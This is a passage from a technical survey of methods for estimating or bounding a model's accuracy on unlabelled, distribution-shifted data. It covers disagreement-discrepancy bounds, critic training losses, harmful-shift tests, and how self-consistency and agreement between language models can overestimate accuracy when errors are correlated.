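Unlike the self-training ensemble, SF-DAP doesn't need labelled source data, because it builds its check model from f. It keeps f's final layers fixed and retrains the earlier ones on the target photos, so that the predictions become confident but remain spread over all the classes. It then changes each photo slightly, in the direction that most alters the check model's prediction, and counts an error if the check model's prediction on the changed photo differs from f's answer on the original. The change is larger for photos on which the check model is uncertain.

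SF-DAP used no source data but had the same average error as representation matching over the 63 pairs. It also ran about three times as fast on two of the Office-31 pairs. However, its training assumes that all classes are equally common in the target, which is far from true of camera-trap photos.

Test-time adaptation raises a related problem, because a model that keeps adapting during use can get worse. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, estimate the accuracy of such a model from a single network. They run each batch of inputs through it ten more times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and measure how often the answers change. A failing model can give the same wrong answer every time, so they increase the estimated error when the predictions concentrate on a few classes:

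estimated error = disagreement × (entropy of the average prediction / maximum entropy)⁻³.

Entropy is highest when the predictions are spread evenly across all classes. If a ten-class model spreads its predictions evenly over only five classes, the ratio is 0.70 and the disagreement is multiplied by 2.9, so a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 29%.

When models adapted to each corruption separately, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.1 points on corrupted CIFAR-10, 8.6 on corrupted CIFAR-100 and 9.6 on corrupted ImageNet, across six adaptation methods. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 6.4, 25.4 and 21.7 points. The comparison did not include the self-training ensemble, which Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues considered unsuitable because it needs labelled source data.

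The estimates were also used to decide when to reset a model to its original state. This raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, but nearly all of the gain came from two adaptation methods that had failed badly. For three of the other four, resetting lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

The correction for concentrated predictions could mislead an ecologist when most photos really are empty. Suppose a ten-class model correctly predicts that 70% of the photos at a windy site are empty, with the rest spread evenly over nine species. The formula multiplies the disagreement by 6, so a 10% disagreement becomes an estimated error of 60%.

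### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some newer studies do not compare their methods with self-training ensembles. *ALSA* (2025), for example, uses Office-31 and MNIST-M but compares its estimates with those of confidence-based methods such as ATC and confidence optimal transport. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* criticises existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation. Self-training ensembles also take evidence from other models, although these usually learn from the same source data as f.

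Researchers still train second models to disagree with f, but often for a different purpose. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) improves the training objective for a critic, a model that learns to disagree with f on the target data. One of its tests uses Detectron, a method that raises an alarm if the critic disagrees with f significantly more often than it would on source data. On records of heart-disease patients, Detectron detected harmful shifts significantly better with the new objective than with the old one. The alarm applies to the whole dataset, so a doctor cannot use it to identify which patients f has misdiagnosed. *ODD* (2025) uses critics to predict accuracy. Its bound has a lower average error than an earlier critic-based bound but holds somewhat less often.

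*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticizes error estimators with provable bounds because they tend to assume that the training data is available and that error rises after the shift, so they can raise false alarms about harmless shifts. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) treats the decision to change a deployed model as a question of how to use a small number of labels, with label-free estimates as one source of evidence.

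## How often are the estimates too optimistic, and can the error be bounded instead?

Accuracy estimates made without labels are much more often too high than too low. In a comparison across 11 image benchmarks, average thresholded confidence (ATC) overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, and average confidence did so in 88%. A developer who would rather be too cautious can calculate an upper bound on the model's error instead. Such bounds are much looser than the estimates and depend on an assumption that the developer cannot confirm without labels.

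### How often the estimates are too high

The comparison comes from Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. The benchmarks include satellite images, tumour slides, corrupted CIFAR photos and the new subpopulations of BREEDS. Rosenfeld and Garg trained networks in five ways, two of them domain-adversarial (DANN and its variant CDAN), and applied temperature scaling before using any of the methods.

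*Coverage* is the fraction of cases in which the true error is no larger than the predicted error. A method whose estimates were too high as often as too low would have a coverage of about 50%. The table shows results for the networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. The last three rows are versions of Dis², Rosenfeld and Garg's bound.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate of accuracy, when too high (points) |
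|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Confidence optimal transport (COT) | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Dis², critic uses features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Dis², critic uses logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

The mean absolute error doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. The figures for ATC imply that its estimates were off by about 2.7 points when they were too low, compared with 8.4 points when they were too high. The overestimates also grew as the true accuracy fell, so the estimates were least reliable for the models whose users most needed a warning.

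*ODD*, by Mishra and Liu, re-ran the comparison and reported similar coverage, with 29% for ATC, 25% for COT and 10% for average confidence. Neither comparison included the self-training ensemble, whose final estimate was too high on four of the six dataset pairs in the earlier table.

One simple remedy is to subtract a fixed number of points from every accuracy estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg learned the size of this deduction from all but one of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one. When they aimed for 95% coverage, both ATC and COT reached 94%. Mean error rose to 14.0 points for COT and to 15.0 for ATC, the same as for Dis² with logits.

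By those two measures, lowering COT's estimate by a learned amount is a reasonable alternative to Dis². But in the remaining failures, COT still overestimated accuracy by 6.5 points and ATC by 8.8, compared with 0.1 for Dis². Learning how much to deduct also requires labelled target data from other shifts that resemble the new one.

### Replacing the true labels with a critic

The *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers is how much more often they disagree on target data than on source data:

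Δ(f, h) = disagreement of f and h on target − disagreement of f and h on source.

The true labels can take the place of h. The deployed model's disagreement with the true labels is its error, so

target error = source error + Δ(f, true labels).

For example, if f misclassifies 10% of source photos and 32% of target photos, its discrepancy with the true labels is 22 points. The equation always holds, but we can't use it directly because we don't have the target labels.

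Dis² therefore replaces the true labels with a critic, a model trained to agree with f on source data and disagree with it on target data. The critic's answers are one possible way to label the photos, chosen to make f look as bad as possible on the target. Nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the true labels are no worse for f than the critic's answers:

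Δ(f, true labels) ≤ Δ(f, critic).

It follows that f's target error is at most its source error plus its discrepancy with the critic.

This assumption is only useful if the critic is fairly simple. An arbitrarily flexible critic could agree with f on every source photo and disagree on every target photo that differs from them, making the error bound 100% for almost any model. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear critics, which take a weighted sum of f's features or logits. They cite earlier evidence that linear classifiers on a network's features can work well even after large shifts. If no such critic can agree with f on the source and disagree with it often on the target, they consider it more likely that f is accurate than that the true labelling is very complicated.

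In the earlier example with two indistinguishable sites, no single estimate can match the error at both, but a single bound can hold at both. Type a made up 60% of source photos and 84% of target photos, and f's error was 20% on the source, 23% at the site with thick vegetation and 12% at the windy site. The critic with the largest discrepancy disagrees with f on type a and agrees on type b, which gives 84 − 60 = 24 points. Adding this to the source error gives a bound of 44%, which is 21 points above the true error at the site with thick vegetation and 32 points above it at the windy site. The bound would fail at a third site where f was wrong on every photo.

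Older bounds have an extra term that Dis² leaves out. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the standard version for two classes:

target error ≤ source error + largest discrepancy + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single critic in the chosen family can achieve. It is large when no critic labels both datasets well, and we generally can't estimate it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg in effect assume that the bound holds without λ. Their critics don't need to reproduce the true labels, as long as one of them is at least as unfavourable to f as the true labels are.

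Stavropoulos also proves a tighter bound. It replaces the first two terms with the largest value, over all critics, of the critic's disagreement with f on the target minus the critic's error on the source. We can estimate this value without target labels, but the bound still includes λ, much as the bound for proxy risk still includes an unknown error rate.

### A worked bound

Measuring error and disagreement on a finite number of photos introduces sampling error, so the full bound adds a margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, if the assumption holds,

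target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, critic) + √[(nₛ + 4nₜ) × ln(1/δ) / (2nₛnₜ)].

Here nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of source and target photos held back from the critic's training, and δ is the failure rate the developer will accept.

Suppose f has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source photos and 30% of target photos. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 5,000 photos of each kind and a failure rate of 1%, the margin is

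√[(5,000 + 20,000) × 4.605 / (2 × 5,000 × 5,000)] = 0.048,

or 4.8 points. The bound is 10 + 25 + 4.8 = 39.8%, so f should be right on at least about 60% of the target photos.

With only 68 target photos, the margin rises to 18.9 points and the bound to about 54%. Some of the BREEDS target sets were this small, which explains some of the most pessimistic results. A shortage of source photos would widen the margin even more, because each one is used to estimate both the source error and the source disagreement. With 68 source photos and 5,000 target photos, the margin would be 37 points.

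The 1% failure rate covers only bad luck in sampling, not the chance that the assumption is false. If f's true target error were 45%, its discrepancy with the true labels would be 35 points, above the critic's 25. The bound of 39.8% would then be wrong, and collecting more photos would shrink the margin and push the bound further below the true error. If the true error were 38%, the assumption would also be false, but the bound would still hold because the margin would cover the gap.

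### The price of caution

The bound from the version of Dis² with a critic on f's logits held in 98.9% of cases, which is consistent with one failure in 90, and that failure was by only 0.1 points. But the bound was 15 points from the true error on average. Lowering the accepted failure rate from 1% to 0.1% made the bound hold in every case and increased the average gap to 17.4 points.

Logits give a tighter bound than features because a network has only one logit per class but usually far more features. A critic with fewer inputs has fewer ways to disagree with f on the target while agreeing with it on the source. If the critic is too restricted, however, it can no longer match the discrepancy of the true labels.

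Rosenfeld and Garg found a partial warning sign that doesn't require labels. When they restricted the critic too severely, it took longer to learn to agree with f on the source data. A score based on this slowdown correlated with how tight the bound was, but not closely enough to reliably detect when the bound had failed.

Labels can sometimes confirm the assumption after the fact. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, Rosenfeld and Garg confirmed it with near certainty for 56% when the critic used features and 26% when it used logits. The results for the other shifts were inconclusive.

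Coverage fell to 75% for models trained with the domain-adversarial methods DANN or CDAN, again with critics on the logits. When the bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by an average of 5.3 points. ATC did worse on these models, with 18% coverage and an average overestimate of 10.0 points.

The bound fails more often for these models because their training makes source and target features hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy could be used to tell them apart. In the worked example, we could guess that a photo is from the target whenever f and the critic disagree, and from the source otherwise. This would be right for 95% of source photos and 30% of target photos, or 62.5% on average. DANN and CDAN change the features so that such guesses fail, which leaves critics with only small discrepancies. The true labels don't depend on the features, so f may still make many mistakes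 on the target.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from the assumption. It applies when the deployed model f was trained this way. Bounds computed with critics that used all the features still covered every case, with a mean error of 19.2 points.

### Does training find the most damaging critic?

The bound is too low if training fails to find the critic with the largest discrepancy. Training cannot maximise the discrepancy directly, because counts of agreements and disagreements don't change smoothly as the critic's weights change. Developers instead minimise two smooth losses, one to increase agreement on the source and one to increase disagreement on the target. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant et al., December 2025) shows that earlier losses can lead to the wrong critic when there are three or more classes.

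To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with f on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source, and agree on all others. Apart from a constant factor, Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement loss is

ln(1 + exp(logit of f's answer − average of the other logits)),

where the logits are the critic's. In Marchant and colleagues' analysis, a ten-class critic trained with this loss disagrees with f only on inputs that are less than 56% as common in the source as in the target.

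The reason is that the two losses change at different rates. Suppose the critic gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. Slightly raising the logit of f's answer reduces the agreement loss at a rate of 0.9 on source inputs and increases the disagreement loss at a rate of 0.5 on target inputs. These effects cancel when source inputs are 0.5 / 0.9 = 56% as common as target inputs. For K classes, this threshold is K / (2K − 2), which is 100% for two classes and falls towards 50% as the number of classes grows.

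For example, suppose one kind of photo makes up 5% of the source data and 7% of the target data. If the critic disagreed with f on these photos, the discrepancy would rise by 2 points. But the source share is 71% of the target share, which is high enough that the old loss makes the critic agree with f, so the bound is 2 points lower than it should be.

Marchant and colleagues propose a simpler disagreement loss,

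−ln(1 − p),

where p is the critic's probability for f's answer. It falls as p falls, however the critic divides the rest of the probability. They present a proof that it is *Bayes consistent*, which means that minimising the losses also maximises the true discrepancy if the data are unlimited and the critic is flexible enough.

This proof has a gap when there are three or more classes. It assumes that a critic that agrees with f must give f's answer a probability p of more than one half, but a smaller p can be enough. Suppose a kind of photo makes up 4% of the source and 5% of the target. The losses are lowest when p = 4/9, or about 0.44, and the critic should disagree with f. It does if it gives the remaining 0.56 to one other class. But if it gives 0.28 to each of two other classes, f's answer is still the most likely, so the critic agrees with f. Both critics minimise the losses, but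 only the first maximises the discrepancy. Counting the critic as agreeing only when p is above one half would close the gap.

Marchant and colleagues re-ran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss still gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. For the domain-adversarial models, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6.

The bounds' failure rates were also closer to the accepted rate, δ, but with both losses they exceeded it when δ was very low. A developer who sets δ to 0.1% should therefore expect more than one failure in a thousand. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess in models whose training was not domain-adversarial. The 130 cases include domain-adversarial models, which may explain some of the difference.

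A larger discrepancy makes a bound safer but looser. The next table gives the true error and the two bounds, in percent, for six unaltered target sets from another of Marchant and colleagues' experiments. Each figure comes from a single run, so the individual differences between the losses are uncertain.

| Source → target | True error | Bound with old loss | Bound with new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
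| CIFAR-10 → new photos | 9.3 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → pixelated photos | 32.0 | 47.9 | 76.9 |
| FMoW → later satellite images | 41.5 | 71.2 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 → motion blur | 35.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| iWildCam → new cameras | 26.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Entity-13 (BREEDS) → new subpopulations | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 |

An error bound of 100% is useless because it holds for every model. The new loss gave such a bound on 7 of the 17 unaltered target sets, compared with 3 for the old loss. Both losses gave a 100% bound on the camera-trap set, even though the model got almost three-quarters of the new photos right. On Entity-13, the new loss gave a bound that was too low.

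In the same experiment, Marchant and colleagues also tested the bounds after making small changes to some of the target photos. They chose the changes to increase f's error without raising the bound. When they changed half of the photos, the new loss found the largest discrepancy in every case, but many bounds failed. On the new CIFAR-10 photos, f's error rose to 35.7% while the bound stayed at 28.5%. The claim that the true labels are not chosen to make f fail is much less convincing when someone chooses the inputs for that purpose.

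### When source and target overlap

Mishra and Liu also found a problem with how the critic is trained, but in their case the critic disagreed with f too much. When the same kind of photo occurs in both source and target, the source loss trains the critic to agree with f on those photos, while the target loss trains it to disagree. In their experiments on artificial data, this conflict made critics disagree with f even on source data, and the bounds were looser than necessary.

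Mishra and Liu's method, ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy), first trains a *domain classifier* to tell source inputs from target inputs. It then multiplies the disagreement loss on each target input by the classifier's probability that the input comes from the target. A target photo that looks just like a source photo gets a low weight, so the loss only weakly pushes the critic to disagree with f there. Mishra and Liu keep the full agreement loss on source photos because otherwise training would not push the critic toward either answer where source and target overlap.

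With critics on the logits, ODD reduced the mean error of the bound from 15.3 to 11.9 points for models without domain-adversarial training. Coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, and the average overestimate when the bound failed rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. For domain-adversarial models, the mean error fell from 8.8 to 7.4 points and coverage fell from 75.0% to 73.3%. The source and target features of these models overlap more, so ODD can count target photos as similar to the source data even when f is often wrong about them.

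The tighter bound also assumes that f's errors in the overlap make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. Mishra and Liu argue that f was trained on many such inputs and should do equally well on them in both datasets. The difference was close to zero in their artificial datasets.

However, the assumption can fail even if f's accuracy on each type of input stays the same. At the site with thick vegetation, types a and b both occur in the source and the target, so we could count all photos as overlap. Apart from the sampling margin, the bound would then equal the source error of 20%. But the true error is 23%, because type a, on which f makes more mistakes, has become more common. Dis² gives a bound of 44% in the same example, which is loose but correct.

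Mishra and Liu's ODD and the new loss from Marchant and colleagues both change how the critic is trained. ODD gives up some coverage for a tighter bound, while the new loss tends to find larger discrepancies and so gives safer but looser bounds. A developer's choice between them depends on how much harm overestimating the model's accuracy would do.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A bound needs hundreds or thousands of target inputs to be tight. A hospital that has just started using a model may have only ten or twenty patients' records, and may simply want to know whether something is wrong. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use critics for this purpose. Their test, Detectron, works as follows:

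1. Train a critic to predict the correct source labels and to disagree with f on the target sample.
2. Train another critic to disagree with f on the target inputs where the first still agrees, and continue with up to five critics.
3. Record the share of target inputs on which any critic disagrees with f.
4. Repeat the process on 100 samples of unused source data, each the same size as the target sample. Raise an alarm if the target share is higher than at least 95% of the source shares.

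The critics' training objective gives very little weight to disagreement. With 20 target inputs, disagreeing with f on all of them counts for less than classifying one more source example correctly. A critic should therefore disagree with f only on inputs whose labels the source data don't determine.

Step 4 is necessary because a flexible critic can learn to disagree with f on some inputs in any small sample, whether or not the distribution has changed. Detectron measures how much easier this is on the target. Because the source samples go through the same process, Detectron can measure disagreement on the inputs it used for training and doesn't have to set any aside. This matters when there are only ten inputs. But training must stop early, because critics trained for too long disagree with f on nearly every input in both samples.

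A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from f and the critics, then compares the entropy of this average on the target and source samples. The table shows how often each version detected a real shift, with false alarms allowed on 5% of unshifted samples. The last column gives the best result from seven other tests, and the best test varied by row.

| Shift | Target inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other test |
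|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → new photos | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Tumour slides → new hospitals | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart-disease records → other hospitals | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
| | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

Detectron did especially well on the tumour slides, where ten images were nearly always enough to raise an alarm. On the new CIFAR-10 photos, ten images were enough only about a third of the time, barely more often than with the next-best test. The absence of an alarm on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

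Detectron's original disagreement loss has the same kind of flaw that Marchant and colleagues found in Dis². They tested their replacement on the heart-disease records, using five levels of severity instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis because all the losses are equivalent for two classes. They measured the probability that a shifted sample gets a higher score than an unshifted one (0.5 is chance). Replacing the loss raised this probability from 0.821 to 0.908 with ten records, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with twenty. With fifty, both losses were nearly perfect, at 0.995 and 1.000.

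An alarm does not show whether the model has lost accuracy, or how much. All three shifts in the table lowered f's accuracy, so these experiments show that Detectron can detect harmful shifts but not that it ignores harmless ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also assume covariate shift, so the test could miss a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* presents D3M, a monitor designed to ignore harmless shifts. Unlike Detectron, it works without keeping the training data available, which privacy rules may forbid in a hospital. D3M trains f with a final layer that produces a probability distribution over the logits. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of f's predictions, so D3M doesn't have to train new critics for each target sample. It records the highest rate at which any version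 disagrees with f's average prediction, first on many samples of held-out source data and then on the target data. It raises an alarm if the target rate is unusually high.

This takes much less computation than training critics, but the versions differ only in the last layer and mostly agree. D3M therefore adds variety by flattening the probabilities and drawing each label at random. Its guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

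## Do these methods work for large language models?

Only some of these methods work for large language models. A model's correct answers tend to be more consistent when the question is repeated, to match other models' answers more often and to have higher confidence scores, so all three signals can help find errors. But accuracy estimates based on these signals are often far too high unless they are corrected with labels. Nobody seems to have tested Chen and colleagues' self-training ensemble on a large language model.

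### What changes

Two classifiers agree if they pick the same label, but two language models can give the same answer in different words, so measuring their agreement requires a test of equivalence. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares maths answers symbolically and multiple-choice answers by letter. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares many short factual answers by counting shared words. This test rejected "Coastal mountains" because the answer key had "the Coast Range". The choice of test therefore affects both the agreement rate and the accuracy that rate is supposed to predict.

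The source data are also harder to define. Developers rarely release a language model's training data, and most of that text has no labels. A user can treat a labelled benchmark as the source instead. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) then needs only a confidence score and a cut-off chosen on the benchmark. Importance weighting could also work if the benchmark covers the kinds of questions in the target data. Critic-based bounds are harder to apply to language models because they need the model's internal features or its scores for a fixed list of answers. Bottman and colleagues could not get the probabilities of alternative words from three of their twelve models.

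A self-training ensemble of language models would require retraining several of them for every new batch of questions. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) object to the amount of computation such ensembles need and note that researchers developed most label-free estimators for image classification. Their method learns from reference models whose accuracy on many datasets is known, then predicts the accuracy of a new model, such as one that turns questions into database queries. It still needs data from the new model's training set and labels for the reference models.

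Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs nothing from the deployed model except its answers, so a user with labelled examples could train small check models to audit a language model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. But no one seems to have published a test of this, and in the original tests on reviews, most of the answers flagged as errors were correct.

### Repeated samples from one model

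Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Self-consistency* means asking the question several times and taking the most common answer. The share of samples that give this answer is used as a confidence score. The disagreement equality applies to two samples from one model just as it does to two training runs, provided the shares are calibrated.

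*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that estimates of accuracy based on self-agreement can be badly calibrated. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants drew 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The last column shows how far average self-agreement would overestimate the accuracy of the majority answer.

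| Model and test | Average self-agreement | Accuracy of majority answer | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPQA | 76% | 40% | 36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPQA | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini told to reason step by step, GPQA | 79% | 58% | 21 |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini told to reason step by step, AIME | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | 46% | 17% | 29 |

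GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on GPQA but no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check of three Claude models, the strongest, Opus 4.7, was similarly overconfident.

Self-agreement was still somewhat useful for ranking answers. Its rank correlation with correctness was positive for every model and test, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

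Drawing more samples does not correct a model's stable preference for a wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the most common answer among many samples will almost certainly be wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this preference from any further dependence between samples.

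### One response or the whole question?

Because a model's answers to the same question can vary, confidence can refer to two things. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence in one response from the model's *expected accuracy* on a question, which is the share of all its possible responses that are correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts. The ideal estimate of its expected accuracy is 0.7, but the ideal confidence in a single response is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 0.7 has zero error as an estimate of expected accuracy, but an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 when compared with individual responses. Yang and colleagues proved that the difference between the two errors always equals the variance in whether the responses are correct.

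A score can estimate either whether a particular response is correct or how often the model answers that question correctly. The distinction hardly matters for estimating accuracy on a whole dataset, because ideal scores of both kinds average out to the model's accuracy. It matters for individual questions. Catching a wrong response requires the first kind of score, while deciding whether to ask again requires the second. If a model's expected accuracy on a question is 30%, four attempts have a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of including a right answer. Someone who knew only that the first response was wrong could not calculate this chance.

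Yang and colleagues used both kinds of score to predict the chance that a model would solve each maths problem in a set at least once in 64 attempts. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on perfect knowledge of whether one response was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was only 0.013 when they used a trained predictor's estimates of expected accuracy, even though those estimates were imperfect.

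### Direct answers and step-by-step answers

A model can also contradict itself in ways that repeated sampling does not reveal. Bottman and colleagues ask a model a question directly, then ask it again in two steps. In one example, they asked who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* is married to, and the model answered Clark Gable, her co-star. Asked in steps, it first named Vivien Leigh and then listed her two husbands. The mismatch correctly flagged the direct answer as wrong.

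They tested twelve models on four datasets of two-step questions, using steps that human annotators had written. For each dataset, they fitted a line on eleven of the models,

accuracy = a × rate of matching answers + b,

and used it to predict the accuracy of the twelfth. The predictions were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 points when the line used the self-consistency of ten samples. The average error was 2.1 to 2.8 points on three of the datasets and 4.7 on DROP, a reading test with many numerical answers, where the worst prediction was off by 13.1 points.

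The prediction for the twelfth model used none of its labels, but fitting the line required the other eleven models' true accuracy on the same questions. Anyone with the labels needed to measure that accuracy could grade the twelfth model directly. The experiment shows that the relationship holds for new models, but a user with an unlabelled dataset would need it to hold for new questions.

The check fails when both routes lead to the same wrong answer, and it wrongly flags a correct answer when the steps are misleading. In another example, the model correctly answered "Greek mythology" to a question about an ancient city. But in the two-step version, the second question asked only what the city was "a part of", and the model named a region of Greece.

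Another model extracted the steps from the reasoning of five models that reason at length before answering. The researchers measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). Adding the two-step check to the self-consistency of three samples raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.13. The combination takes six model calls per question and the baseline takes three, although Bottman and colleagues call this an equal-cost comparison.

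### Agreement between different models

Agreement-on-the-line works for some language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tests it on models trained on large general datasets and then briefly fine-tuned for one task. Fine-tuned copies of the same model tend to stay alike, so they may agree too often on the target data. To counter this, each copy's final layer was given a different random starting point. On reading-comprehension questions about Reddit posts, the estimates were then off by an average of 3.5% of the true score. The average error was 9.6% when the copies differed only in the order of their training examples, and 13.9% when they differed only in which examples they saw.

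Groups built from different language models also worked. With a mix of GPT-2, OPT and Llama models, ALine-D's error was 3.6% on the Reddit questions, compared with 19.1% for ATC and 30.9% for average confidence. ATC was slightly better on new Wikipedia questions, with an error of 5.2% compared with 6.3% for ALine-D.

These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and all had been fine-tuned on labelled source data. The method did not work reliably on versions of a model saved during its general training and tested without fine-tuning. Many people now prompt language models instead of fine-tuning them.

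Liu used agreement between prompted models to choose among answers. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, and the method selected the answer that most of them gave. On 674 olympiad maths problems, this was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for self-consistency, which selected the most common answer among twelve samples from one of the models. Different models tended to make different mistakes on these problems, so the right answer got more votes. However, Liu also found that self-consistency can be better calibrated than agreement between models even when it selects worse answers, so the method that chooses better answers does not always estimate accuracy better.

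### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Different language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong choices would match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

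The effect on an accuracy estimate depends on how often both models are wrong. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett and colleagues write this joint error rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

| Per 100 questions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
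|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Agreement | 66.4% | 79.2% | 85.6% |
| True accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of each model's errors that agreement hides | 12% | 36% | 48% |

Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.38 to 0.53 on three sets of questions. At ρ = 0.5, agreement happens to be within one percentage point of the true accuracy in this example, but more than a third of each model's errors go undetected. At higher correlations, agreement overestimates accuracy.

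Agreement also gives both models the same estimate, even if one is much better. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and the other 70%, and both are wrong on 7% of questions. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those questions, as before, they agree on 71.2% of all questions, which is 1.2 points too high for the weaker model and 18.8 points too low for the stronger one. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, they likewise found that this overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader and underestimated that of stronger ones.

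Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example with two 80% accurate models, this would reduce the joint error rate only from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured share of false claims that both probes accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families with this type of probe, but with another type it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the families differ.

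**Larger groups.** Adding models provides less new evidence when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models. By a standard formula, they are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

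Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and errors are uncorrelated in every pair, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 25% of questions. Josef Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed figure comes from only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise agreement can understate the errors common to a large group.

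Disagreement can't reveal an error when every model gives the same wrong answer. The four models Liu tested did this on none of the 60 AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options. The last figure may be too high, because the models' consensus was right on only 45.8% of MMLU-Pro questions, while Josef Chen measured 85.0% accuracy on a smaller sample for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four. Liu's prompts or grading may have caused some of the errors.

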